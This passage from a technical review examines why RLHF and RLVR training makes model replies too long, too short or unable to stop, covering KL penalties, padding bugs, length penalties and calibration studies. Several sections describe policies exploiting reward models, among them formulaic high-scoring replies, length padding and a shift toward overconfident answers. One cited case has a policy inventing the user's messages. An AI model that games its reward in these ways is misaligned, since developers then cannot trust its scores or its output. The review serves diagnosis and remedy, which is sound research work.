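Apart from the DPO results, most of this evidence comes from RLVR. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, lists reward models' length bias in RLHF and GRPO's length bias in RLVR as separate possible causes of verbose code. It notes that neither original study measured code quality.

The arithmetic only requires that each reply gets a single score, whether or not a program checks the reply. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF and RLVR set-ups score replies this way.

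| Derivation | What happens with a learned reward |
|---|---|
| GRPO's division by length | It still applies, but to replies above and below the group's average score instead of right and wrong ones. |
| GSPO's clipping of whole replies | It still applies if the two limits differ. |
| Value function copied from a reward model | It applies directly, because the practice comes from RLHF. |
| Decay of the final reward in PPO | It still applies, but less strongly in short replies. |
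| Sign of the reward in PPO | It applies until the value function has learned the typical score. |
| DPO's sum over tokens | It applies directly, because DPO learns from preferences. |

With λ at 0.95, about 7% of the final reward would still reach the first token of the 53-token Reddit summaries, but almost none would reach the start of a long mathematical solution. This decay should therefore be a smaller problem for ordinary chat replies than for reasoning models.

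The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so adding 5 points to every score leaves its preferences unchanged. But the added points could turn negative rewards positive, and if Fatemi and colleagues are right about the effect of the reward's sign, that would shorten PPO's replies early in training. An experiment could test this by adding different constants to the same reward model's scores.

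The lengths measured in RLVR apply less well to RLHF than the derivations do, partly because longer reasoning can help in mathematics. The Dr. GRPO and ByteDance experiments also lacked the KL penalty that limits how far the policy moves in most RLHF runs. Liu, Chen and colleagues thought they could omit it because a program that checks answers stays accurate however far the policy moves.

The reward can change how averaging the loss within each reply affects length. In NVIDIA's RLHF experiments with a seven-billion-parameter reward model, this averaging helped to suppress growth in length, although it lengthened wrong answers in the mathematics experiments. This is probably because the reward model favoured long replies, so many of the positive advantages went to them. Averaging divides the loss by the reply's length, so among replies with positive advantages, it reinforces each token more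 strongly in the shorter ones.

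## Staying close to the starting model and learning to stop

Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's text much the same, but it changes how replies end. Huang and colleagues took summaries from fine-tuned one-billion-parameter models and checked which token the original pretrained model ranked as most likely at each point. Most tokens matched. The differences were mainly at the start and the end. The fine-tuned models ended their summaries with the end-of-sequence token, while the pretrained model kept writing. Given a post about a mother's loud television, the pretrained model wrote a complaint about the mother and then an unrelated story about a faulty computer.

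A model that cannot end its replies can therefore read like the model from before RLHF, even if the rest of its training worked. RLHF may have moved the policy too little from a starting model that rambles. SFT may never have taught the starting model to stop. Or the starting model may have been able to stop before reinforcement learning damaged that ability.

### What the KL penalty allows

The RLHF objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution for any β above zero. The ideal policy gives each reply this probability:

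ideal probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of "reference probability × exp(reward / β)" over all possible replies to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for the reward and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes:

β × log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ ideal policy)

Z does not depend on the policy, and KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy matches the ideal one exactly.

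Suppose the reference model gives a curt reply with probability 0.1, a good reply with probability 0.3 and a rambling reply with probability 0.6. A flawed reward scores them 1.0, 0.8 and 0. The table shows the ideal policy for three values of β.

| Policy | Curt | Good | Rambling | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0 |
| β = 10 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.001 |
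| β = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 2.04 |

With β at 10, the policy is almost the same as the starting model. It still rambles 58% of the time, although rambling gets no reward. With β at 0.05, the policy collapses into short replies. The curt reply's reward is 0.2 points higher than the good reply's. Dividing 0.2 by 0.05 gives 4, and exp(4) is about 55, so training multiplies the curt reply's probability by about 55 times as much as the good reply's.

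Average reward rises all the way down the table, while the probability of the good reply rises and then falls, peaking at 56% when β is about 0.31. No choice of β makes up for the flaw in the reward. If the curt and good replies swapped scores, the good reply would have a probability of 99% at β = 0.05, so a weak penalty does no harm here when the reward is right.

The formula also shows how a bad starting model limits what a policy can learn. Suppose the starting model is 1,000 times as likely to keep writing after an answer as to stop there. For the policy to be equally likely to do either, the reply that stops must score higher by β × log 1,000, or about 6.9 × β. That is 0.35 points when β is 0.05 and 69 points when β is 10. The policy can never produce a reply to which the starting model gives zero probability, however high it scores.

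In *Secrets of RLHF*, Zheng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter policy with several values of β and found that a weaker penalty led to higher rewards and a larger departure from the starting model. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) removed the penalty in an experiment with Reddit summaries. With β at zero instead of 0.05, average length was 220 instead of 51 (the paper gives no unit), and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 42% instead of 58%.

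But a tighter constraint doesn't reliably keep reply length from drifting. The stronger penalty that Singhal and colleagues tried left RLCD replies as long as before. In the Pythia experiments, length explained more of the change in policies that stayed close to their reference models.

### What the ideal solution leaves out

The formula describes the policy training would reach if it worked perfectly and ran long enough. It has no term for the learning rate or the number of updates. A short run with β = 0.05 may leave the policy as close to the reference model as the ideal policy for β = 10, so rambling replies don't prove the penalty was too strong. The formula also doesn't account for replies the policy never samples. If proper endings are rare, most GRPO groups contain none, and training has few chances to reinforce them.

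The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that improves replies to one prompt can worsen replies to another. When two replies have equal rewards, the ideal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. If a policy loses its ability to stop and gains no reward, it has departed from the ideal policy, and a calculation based on the ideal policy would not predict this failure.

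DPO gives one example of such a gap. Huang and colleagues found that its implicit reward generally fell during training for both preferred and rejected summaries. If the reward for a summary falls to −0.5 with β at 0.05, the policy writes that summary about 22,000 times less often than the reference model does. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two summaries' rewards, so it can still decrease when both fall, as long as the rejected summary's reward falls further. The lost probability must go to replies outside the dataset, and nothing in the loss ensures that those replies are good or that they end.

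### How padding can hide the end of a reply

Huang and colleagues warn against reusing the end-of-sequence token as filler. For example, a training batch might contain one reply of four tokens and another of seven, each followed by the end-of-sequence token. The software adds three filler tokens to the shorter one so that both take up eight positions, then skips the filler when it computes the loss.

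With a separate filler token, the loss covers five positions in the first reply and eight in the second, including both endings. If the end-of-sequence token is also the filler, the first reply finishes with four of these tokens and the second with one. A rule that skips every filler token then skips all five, including the two real endings, so the model is trained on every word of the replies but not on ending them.

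The loss curve barely shows the problem, because each reply is missing only the token that marks its end. After the last word, the model does what it learned to do in pretraining, which is often to keep writing. Huang and colleagues recommend a special padding token. They suspect that it doesn't matter which token marks the end, as long as every training reply includes one.

The same confusion can affect the reward. The paper's code locates the end of a reply by finding the first padding token and stepping back one position. If the padding token is also the end-of-sequence token, this selects the last word instead of the end-of-sequence token. In an example from the paper, the reward model's output was 0.24 at the final question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token after it. A reward model that is always scored at the last word gives the same score to a finished reply and to one that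 the cap cut off at that word, so its scores cannot train the policy to stop.

### Replies that reach the cap

A reply that fills all the available positions has no padding after it, so Huang and colleagues' code takes the reward model's output at the last token, whatever that token is. If the reply is unfinished, that output is meaningless, and a fixed score of −1 keeps PPO from training on it.

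Programs that check answers cause a different problem. Suppose two replies give the right answer at token 300, but one stops there and the other repeats the answer until it reaches the token limit. If the program can find the answer in both, they both get full marks and GRPO gives them the same advantage, so the reward does nothing to encourage stopping.

Developers have to guard against these faults themselves. In the July 2026 documentation for TRL, a widely used open-source training library, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page lists a default reply length of 53 tokens, the figure from the Reddit experiment. A developer who trained a chat assistant without changing this default would cut off most replies. By default, the trainer also applies no stop token and no penalty for a missing ending. The page recommends the penalty. Its benchmark command sets both options, but its introductory command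 sets only the penalty.

The library's penalty also differs from the one in the paper it is based on. Huang and colleagues replace an unfinished reply's score with −1, whereas Hugging Face subtracts a fixed amount from it. If the reward model gives an unfinished reply 3 points, replacing the score lowers it to −1, but subtracting 1 lowers it only to 2, which is still higher than the score of a finished reply that gets 1.5.

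Replacing an unfinished reply's score with −1 penalizes it only if finished replies usually score higher than that. In the example about someone who had fallen for a friend, the SFT model's finished summary scored −3.4, so on that scale a policy would gain 2.4 points by never ending. That score came from a larger reward model than the one used to train the policy, and the trained policies did learn to end their summaries. But a developer who uses −1 with another reward model should first check how that model scores finished replies.

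Too harsh a penalty for unfinished replies can cause short collapse. Suppose a detailed reply scores 2 points when it finishes but overruns the length cap 20% of the time, while a brief reply scores 1 point and always finishes. If unfinished replies score −1, the detailed reply averages 1.4 points, more than the brief one. If they score −10, it averages −0.4, and the policy scores higher by being brief. Raising the cap enough for the detailed reply to finish would remove this incentive.

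Another option is to leave unfinished replies out of the loss. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* describes a setting that does this and notes that it is recommended for stability in DAPO, a variant of GRPO. EasyDeL, another training library, has the same setting, and it is off by default in both. The setting prevents a misleading score from affecting the policy, but it also removes any direct penalty for running on. If 90% of replies reach the cap, the policy learns only from the other 10%, and if all of them reach it, the policy learns nothing.

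Some run-on output is caused by the generation software's settings rather than by training. Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria* explains that Hugging Face's generation software checks a list of stopping rules after every token, and that several files specify which token ends a reply. If those files name different tokens, the software may keep generating after the model has produced its end-of-sequence token. The text that follows is meaningless, and to a user the model seems unable to stop. A developer can check for this fault by searching the raw output for the end-of-sequence token, and if it is there, more training won't help.

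### A policy that wrote the user's messages

Shen and colleagues give an example of run-on output from a policy trained with PPO. A user called for killing all politicians. The policy asked whether the user was serious, then wrote the user's answer itself and carried on the conversation alone through three invented user messages. It objected to violence in its own turns and defended it in the user's. The last invented message thanked the policy for an honest conversation, and the policy replied politely.

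The team describes this as a collapse caused by over-optimization of the reward model. They speculate that optimization in a harmful direction made the policy lose its ability to follow instructions. For comparison, they print the reply of a policy trained with their own reward model, from which they had tried to remove the preference for longer replies. That policy refused in 294 characters and stopped, while the invented conversation ran to 962.

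The guess is plausible, but the format of the training data is a simpler explanation for the form the text took. During SFT, the team labeled each turn as the human's or the assistant's, and some of the data were multi-turn conversations. In these, the human's next message usually follows the assistant's reply, so a policy that fails to end its turn will tend to write one. This explanation requires only that the policy stopped ending its turns, not that it lost its general ability to follow instructions. The invented replies were also coherent and on topic, which suggests that much of the SFT model's skill was intact.

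The reward may also have encouraged the policy to continue the conversation. Refusals are usually short, and this reward model gave higher scores to long text. Continuing the conversation let the policy add text while still condemning violence. The other policy's polite refusal fits this explanation, since that policy was trained on a reward with less length bias.

One reply from each policy is weak evidence for any of these explanations. Shen and colleagues don't report how often the policy wrote the user's turns, what its KL divergence was, or how the SFT model answered the same message. If the SFT model also wrote the user's turns, the fault existed before PPO, so over-optimization did not create it.

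### Signs of collapse during training

Zheng and colleagues give a fuller description of a policy that collapses under ordinary PPO. The reward kept rising and the training loss settled down, as they would in a successful run, yet people and GPT-4 did not judge the replies to be better. The policy had found fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores. Three other changes accompanied the failure:

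- Replies became uniformly longer.
- Perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. A value of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens, and a value of 1 to complete certainty. Low values therefore suggest that the policy is repeating a formula.
- The distribution of rewards developed a long tail, with some replies scoring far from the rest. Before the collapse, its shape had been stable.

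KL divergence from the SFT model also changed sharply when human judgements and reward scores stopped agreeing. Zheng and colleagues argue that some prompts allow higher rewards than others, so a healthy policy's reward should not keep rising on all of them, and that the best version of the policy comes from before the collapse. Standardizing the rewards and clipping them to a narrow range made training look stable for a while, but length, KL and perplexity were drifting in a way that implied a later collapse. Only a KL penalty or a bonus for varied output kept training stable for long, and the team recommends the KL penalty because the bonus was very sensitive to its settings.

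These are signs of a collapse into long, formulaic replies. A policy that collapses into short ones could have the same low perplexity while its replies get shorter. Low perplexity also doesn't prove that RLHF caused the fault, because a pretrained model stuck in a loop assigns a high probability to its next token too.

*Escaping Policy Contraction* (2026) adds a support retention ratio, which is the share of the SFT model's replies that still have a non-negligible probability under the trained policy. In the invented example with β at 0.05, only the rambling reply falls below 1%. If 1% is the threshold, the ratio is 40%, because rambling made up 60% of the SFT model's replies. Losing those replies is an improvement, so a low ratio is a fault only when the lost replies include good ones.

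### Telling under-training from over-optimization

An under-trained policy and an over-optimized one can both write past the end of an answer. Weakening the KL penalty or training for longer may help the under-trained policy, but makes the over-optimized one worse. KL divergence from the reference model helps distinguish them, because it is low in the first case and high in the second. The reference model's replies to the same prompts show whether the problem existed before RLHF.

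| Cause of the run-on output | KL divergence | Reference model's replies | Likely effect of more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF moved the policy too little | Low | Often ramble, but sometimes end properly | Improvement, if the reward favors ending |
| SFT never taught the model to stop | Low | Almost never end properly | Little change, because the policy has few proper endings to learn from |
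| RLHF damaged the ability to stop | High | Usually end properly | Further damage |

In the two runs where Huang and colleagues' one-billion-parameter policies dropped the spaces between words, total KL divergence was high, at around 50 and 85 per summary, or roughly 0.9 and 1.6 per token if the summaries used all 53 tokens. With β at 0.05, the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.3 points. Both runs still had unusually high reward after subtracting the penalty, so the reward model's score had risen by more than the penalty.

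RLHF alone is not enough if the starting model cannot already produce usable replies. Zheng and colleagues tried PPO on a pretrained model without SFT. Its language ability deteriorated severely, and its replies earned lower rewards than those of a policy that started from the SFT model. It is therefore safer to teach the model to end its replies during SFT than to rely on PPO to teach this.

However, a low KL divergence suggests under-training only if the replies are no better than the reference model's. Zheng and colleagues also found that RLHF could improve replies considerably while KL divergence stayed close to zero.

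Many current runs don't record KL. In the June 2026 documentation, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* sets β to zero by default because several studies found the KL penalty unnecessary for GRPO, and it logs KL only when β is not zero. It does log the share of replies that reach the cap and the average length of those that end properly. A developer can still estimate KL by keeping a copy of the starting model and comparing the probabilities of sampled replies under both models.

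The total can also understate a fault that affects a single token. In the earlier example, making a model far less likely to end a finished answer added only about 1.76 to the KL divergence, well below the values of 50 and 85. A policy that otherwise writes like its reference model could therefore lose its ability to stop without a large rise in KL. A more direct test is to take finished replies from the SFT model and measure the probability that each model gives to the end-of-sequence token after the last word. If that probability is 90% for the reference model and 10% for the policy, RLHF caused the fault, but if it is 10% for both, the policy inherited the fault from the reference model.

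## What happens when each supposed cause is removed

Comparing a policy with its reference model can show when a fault appeared, but not what caused it. A stronger test is to change one part of training, keep the rest fixed, and train again. The five explanations predict different results for this test.

| Supposed cause | What to change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
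| Reward | Take length out of the score, or stop rewarding replies that merely avoid faults | Padding or short collapse disappears under the same algorithm |
| Training data | Balance or rewrite the examples | A new reward model loses the bias, and its policy keeps a steady length |
| Model size | Use a larger reward model or policy | Length steadies with the same data and training recipe |
| Algorithm | Stop the loss from treating long and short replies differently | Length stops drifting under the same reward |
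| Tie to the starting model | Change β, or teach the starting model to stop | Run-on replies end, while padding remains |

Some of these tests have already shown that reply length has more than one cause. Kim and colleagues shortened replies by rewriting preference pairs, and Singhal and colleagues did so by balancing them. Correcting the GRPO and GSPO losses also changed reply length, although the reward was the same within each comparison. Remedies aimed at length itself test whether a preference for length is the main problem with a policy whose replies grow.

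### Taking length out of the reward model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept the preference pairs and gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training puts the sum of the two into the Bradley-Terry formula, so together they have to account for people's choices. A second loss separates them:

length loss = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

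The lowest possible value is −1, which occurs when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A third term penalizes overlap between the internal features used for the two scores. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

The team trained ODIN on 22,065 comparisons of chat replies, starting from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Kendall's rank correlation between length and reward was 0.422 for an ordinary reward model and 0.008 for ODIN. ODIN's accuracy was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%.

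The separation was less complete than those figures suggest. In test pairs where people preferred the shorter reply, ODIN scored it higher only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for the ordinary model. Where people preferred the longer reply, ODIN scored it higher 82.4% of the time, down from 86.8%. People preferred the longer reply in 66% of the pairs, so the ordinary model must have scored the longer reply higher in about 78% of all pairs, and ODIN in about 73%. The correlation can still be near zero because it pools replies to different prompts, whereas each pair compares replies to the same prompt.

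Chen and colleagues trained policies with many settings and plotted the best score at each average reply length, using GPT-4 to compare the replies with Vicuna-7B's on 300 prompts. When replies averaged 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policies scored higher than the best policies trained with the ordinary reward model. This held for both PPO and ReMax, an algorithm without a value function, even though the team searched more settings for the ordinary reward model, including length penalties. Eight students who compared replies of similar average length also preferred ODIN's.

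These comparisons match replies by length, so they show better content at a given length but don't measure how much less replies grew. The selected ODIN policies averaged 230 to 260 tokens, compared with 220 for the starting model, so replies could still grow somewhat. Later findings on ODIN's effect differ. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, it halved reply length but lowered the win rate, while *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that it mainly shifted preference towards medium-length replies.

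### Correcting the scores afterwards

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the reward model's scores without changing the model. They treat each score as the sum of a reply's real merit and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they either average the scores of replies with similar lengths or fit a line through those scores, giving more weight to replies closer in length. They then subtract the bonus from the score.

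Suppose replies of about 1,500 characters score 2.0 on average and replies of about 500 characters score 1.2. A long reply that scores 2.3 is 0.3 above the average for its length, and a short one that scores 1.8 is 0.6 above, so the short reply ranks higher after the correction. The correction is fair only if, as the method assumes, long replies are no better than short ones on average. Otherwise it also subtracts real differences in quality.

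The average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench measures only how well the corrected scores rank existing replies. A plain penalty of 0.001 points per character produced a gain of 2.18 points.

To measure the effect on policies, the team took five replies to each of about 60,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest, and trained on the pairs with DPO. The table shows average reply length in characters on AlpacaEval and, in brackets, the length-controlled win rate.

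| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Original scores | Plain penalty | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 1,967 (23.9%) | 2,404 (41.8%) | 1,989 (50.0%) | 1,867 (51.4%) |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 1,967 (23.9%) | 2,438 (41.0%) | 1,996 (48.4%) | 1,858 (50.5%) |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 1,521 (47.0%) | 2,365 (62.8%) | 1,491 (67.5%) | 1,798 (69.5%) |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 1,521 (47.0%) | 2,106 (63.2%) | 1,426 (66.3%) | 1,780 (70.5%) |

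This is strong evidence that the reward can make replies longer. Within each row, the candidate replies, the starting model and the algorithm stayed the same, and only the scores used to select the pairs changed. With Llama, replies grew by more than 20% under the original scores but shrank slightly under the calibrated ones. With Gemma, between a third and just under half of the growth remained after calibration, so either some length bias remained or the longer replies were often better.

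Correcting for length recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Gemma's average accuracy on eight general benchmarks fell from 63.7% to 55.3% when it trained on GRM's original scores, and was 58.3% when it trained on the length-corrected scores. The experiment used fixed replies, so Gemma could not write new ones that exploited the corrected scores.

Lamparth and colleagues retested the calibration with best-of-N selection, which samples several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Across five reward models, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval when they pooled all the replies. Within single prompts, however, the four newer reward models now favored shorter replies, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before calibration. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, all five favored longer replies after calibration.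 A correction that removes most of the length bias on average can therefore still leave a bias toward shorter or longer replies on particular prompts.

A score with no information about length also can't reflect whether a user wants one sentence or an essay. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues train the reward model to separate preferences about content from the length that a prompt requests. For instance, an 80-word answer about Jupiter meets a 100-word limit but breaks a 50-word one, although its content is equally good in both cases. They apply the idea to reward models and to DPO, and report less length bias and better adherence to length instructions, which models fine-tuned in the usual way had consistently struggled to follow.

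### Taking length out of the DPO loss

Length-regularized DPO, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a term to DPO's margin:

m = β × (log ratio of preferred reply − log ratio of rejected reply) + α × (tokens in preferred reply − tokens in rejected reply)

Suppose α is 0.01 and the policy still matches its reference model, so both log ratios are zero. If the preferred reply is 100 tokens longer, the new term raises the margin to 1, which reduces the update to about 54% of its usual strength. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the margin is −1 and the update rises to about 146%. The policy therefore learns less from pairs in which length could explain the choice. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the ideal policy under this loss is the one RLHF would reach if α were subtracted from the reward for each token.

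The effect of penalizing length varies widely. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), the average length was 1,709 after repeated rounds of DPO, 1,613 with length-regularized DPO, and 1,689 with a plain penalty on the reward. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested length-regularized DPO on MultiPref, a dataset with human labels, where it removed 77% to 89% of the length DPO had added. But the policies then preferred the shorter reply in the pairs affected by length bias, so the method reversed the bias.

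The 2024 Pythia study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that this length correction shifted the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop over-optimization. This suggests that length was not the only thing the policies were over-optimizing.

Changing how DPO adds up its log ratios is a more direct test of the algorithm. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) introduced SamPO, which reduces the influence of length by sampling tokens from the replies before comparing them. It also trained DPO on different subsets of the same preference pairs. The results varied with the difference in length between the replies, and training on pairs with longer preferred replies gave results similar to training on the full set.

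In *BA-DPO*'s tests on MultiPref, SamPO produced longer replies than ordinary DPO, both for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and for one with 8 billion. SamPO should have shortened replies if DPO's sum over tokens were the main cause of their growth there. It is hard to tell whether the extra length improved the replies, because the judge for the larger model ranked the methods in order of length.

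### When another fault takes the place of length

A length correction can also make the policy worse in another way. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. If a reward overvalues both length and confidence, removing the bonus for length leaves the bonus for confidence, and the policy may learn to exploit that more.

They tested this with GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model from Meta. The rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues had examined. The team trained for 600 steps on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset with β = 0.02, and changed only the strength of a length penalty:

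reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

The penalty strength λ was 0, 4 or 8, with four runs at each value, each using a different random seed. The table compares the runs with no penalty (λ = 0) to those with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
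| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is 1 if the policy is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, and 0.5 if its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Under the penalty, the policy became more confident while getting more open-ended questions wrong. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only reply length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

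Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the model before RLHF, so the penalty caused the change. Reduced hedging is one likely explanation, because phrases such as "this may depend on" add tokens, and removing them makes a reply both shorter and more confident. Accuracy could also have fallen because shorter answers leave out intermediate steps, which would make the loss a direct effect of brevity rather than a substitute bias.

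The penalty was also heavy. At λ = 8, saving 25 tokens was worth two points of reward, which corresponds to an 88% preference in the Bradley-Terry formula. A smaller penalty might have done less damage.

Sycophancy did not change significantly in these runs, although the team had reason to expect a change. They had collected 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, controlling for model and prompt. A reward for brevity could therefore also favor agreement. Whether it does so during training depends on the replies the policy can produce and on the rest of the reward.

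Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can rule out such a substitution. Their proof uses a reward that is the sum of length, confidence and real quality. When the correction removes length, the trained policy's average quality falls by the covariance of length and quality in the starting model's replies, divided by β. With β equal to 1, quality falls by 0.5 if the covariance is 0.5, meaning longer replies tend to be better, and rises by 0.5 if the covariance is −0.5, meaning they tend to be worse. The reward model and its benchmark score are the same in both cases.

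Of the 30 published remedies in the team's survey, five made replies worse in at least one setting. Another 12 improved the trained policy by the measures their developers chose, but the developers did not track enough other features to rule out that one problem had replaced another. For the remaining 13, no one measured quality in a trained policy. The team recommends training or selecting replies from at least two starting models and measuring confidence and sycophancy along with length and correctness.

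The calibration experiment supports the claim that a reward's preference for length can make replies grow, but it doesn't follow that this preference is what makes the policy bad. If it were, removing it should improve the replies and leave other faults unchanged, but in the GRPO runs open-question accuracy fell by 15 points. In such a case, length may be just the most noticeable symptom of a reward that measures quality poorly.

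In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues measure a more general sign of reward exploitation than length, a quantity in the model's last layer that they call energy loss. It rises gradually during reinforcement learning, and an excessive rise accompanies replies that exploit the reward. Their version of PPO penalizes that rise instead of length, and they report less exploitation and better RLHF results.

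A length penalty can also have good side effects. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes GRPO runs on mathematics with Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B. The trained models took more shortcuts, but when a test question came with a hint, their written reasoning was more likely to mention using it, even compared with the original models' replies of the same length.

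### How a length penalty causes short collapse

A penalty meant to stop runaway replies can make them collapse. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) gives the simplest version, which subtracts a fixed amount λ for each token:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

Suppose a policy can work through a problem in 2,000 tokens and be right 60% of the time, or guess in 50 tokens and be right 10% of the time. The last two columns show the average reward for each choice.

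| λ | Long right answer | Short wrong answer | Working it through | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.0002 | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.0003 | 0.40 | −0.015 | 0.00 | 0.085 |
| 0.0006 | −0.20 | −0.03 | −0.60 | 0.07 |

With a length penalty of λ = 0.0006, a short wrong answer scores higher than a long right one, and the fault is easy to see. At 0.0003, the long right answer still scores far higher, but guessing has a better average score because working through the problem often fails. Guessing becomes the better strategy at about 0.00026, but that threshold would be about 0.00044 if working through the problem succeeded 95% of the time. The same penalty can therefore remove padding from answers to easy problems and necessary reasoning from answers to hard ones.

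Fatemi and colleagues object to per-token penalties because different problems need different lengths. They prefer to discount the reward by multiplying it by a number slightly below 1 for every token, so that a long right answer always scores above a wrong one. With a factor of 0.9995, a right answer scores 0.37 points after 2,000 tokens, but less than 0.01 after 10,000.

*ExpThink* (2026) produced the collapse in a real model with 1.5 billion parameters. The team reduced the reward for correct answers that were too long, and varied the size of the reduction. When these answers earned nothing, the same as wrong ones, the model learned to write very short replies that were mostly wrong. Its accuracy fell to 7.9% on AIME 2024 and 43.6% on MATH-500, well below its accuracy before this training. Giving overlong correct answers 0.3 points restored some accuracy. With 0.7 points, accuracy on most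 benchmarks was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than with the team's chosen setting, but the average reply was more than 50% longer.

A cap on reply length during training can act as a hidden length penalty. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* tested plain GRPO with a cap of about 4,000 tokens and a reward for correctness alone. Replies shortened sharply early in training and kept shortening until they were as short as, or shorter than, those from methods with an explicit length reward. The researchers also took replies of up to about 8,000 tokens from the starting model and cut them off at 4,000. About 29% of the correct replies then failed the check, usually because they had lost only the final answer or the last few steps. A sound solution that overran the cap earned the same reward as a wrong one. When experiments add a length penalty and a low cap together,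 researchers may therefore attribute the cap's effect to the penalty.

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argue in *DLER* that accuracy is lost because of inadequate optimization during reinforcement learning, not because the penalties are crude. They used truncation itself as the penalty. The algorithm may well matter, but in the *ExpThink* comparison, changing only the penalty was enough to cause the collapse.

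The effect of a length penalty also depends on the starting model. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained a model to multiply lists of numbers and then applied the same length penalty to an early and a late checkpoint. Training from the early checkpoint failed, while training from the late one, taken after 50,000 pretraining steps, produced a model that was accurate and brief. The late checkpoint could already reach right answers in replies of medium length, so the penalty could reinforce those replies. A model that can be brief only by guessing has no reliably correct shorter replies to reinforce.

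### Shortening only the right answers

One remedy is to reward brevity only in correct answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and brevity earns up to 0.9. If any reply can earn the brevity points, a very short wrong answer scores 0.9, almost as much as a long correct one. If only correct answers can earn them, the wrong answer scores 0.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared rewarding brevity in all answers with rewarding it only in right answers, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and keeping the other training settings unchanged. Rewarding only right answers for brevity gave higher accuracy and shorter replies. Rewarding wrong answers for brevity as well had made replies longer. The paper's explanation is that short wrong answers and long right answers earned similar rewards, so the pressure to shorten right answers was weak.

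The restriction does not fully protect long right answers, because GRPO compares each reply with its group. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the model Metis-1.6, describes a rule for groups of 16 replies. A right answer earned 1 point if it was no longer than the median right answer and 0.5 if it was longer, while a wrong answer earned 0.

In a group of 16 replies, if eight are right, four short and four long, the group averages 0.375 points. A long right answer scores above that average, so training makes it more probable. If 12 are right, six short and six long, the average rises to 0.5625, and training makes the long right answers less probable. This happens once more than two thirds of the replies are right, which means at least 11 of the 16. As the policy improves on a problem, the penalty therefore starts to suppress right answers only because they are longer than the median.

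The proposed fix sets the advantage of a correct answer to zero whenever it would be negative. Training still reinforces short correct answers and penalizes wrong ones, but it doesn't directly change the probability of long correct answers. Padding in correct answers then becomes less common only indirectly, as shorter answers become more probable.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates a related problem. With 16 replies, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is 0.33 whether 2 are right or 14, so it doesn't distinguish hard questions from easy ones. *ExpThink* divides by the number of right answers instead, so each right answer counts for more when there are few of them. The paper reports that dividing by the standard deviation gave the model no incentive to write less on easy questions or to improve its accuracy on hard ones.

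These remedies all rely on a program that checks whether an answer is right. A developer training on chat has only the reward model for that, and the reward model may be the source of the bias.

### What remains in dispute

Researchers still disagree about whether the length bias begins in the labels or in the model that learns from them. ODIN weakened the bias without changing the labels, which suggests that it begins in the model. *BA-DPO* tested Group-DRO, a method that can correct for differences between annotators, and found no effect on length because the annotators shared the bias. This is evidence that the bias begins in the labels.

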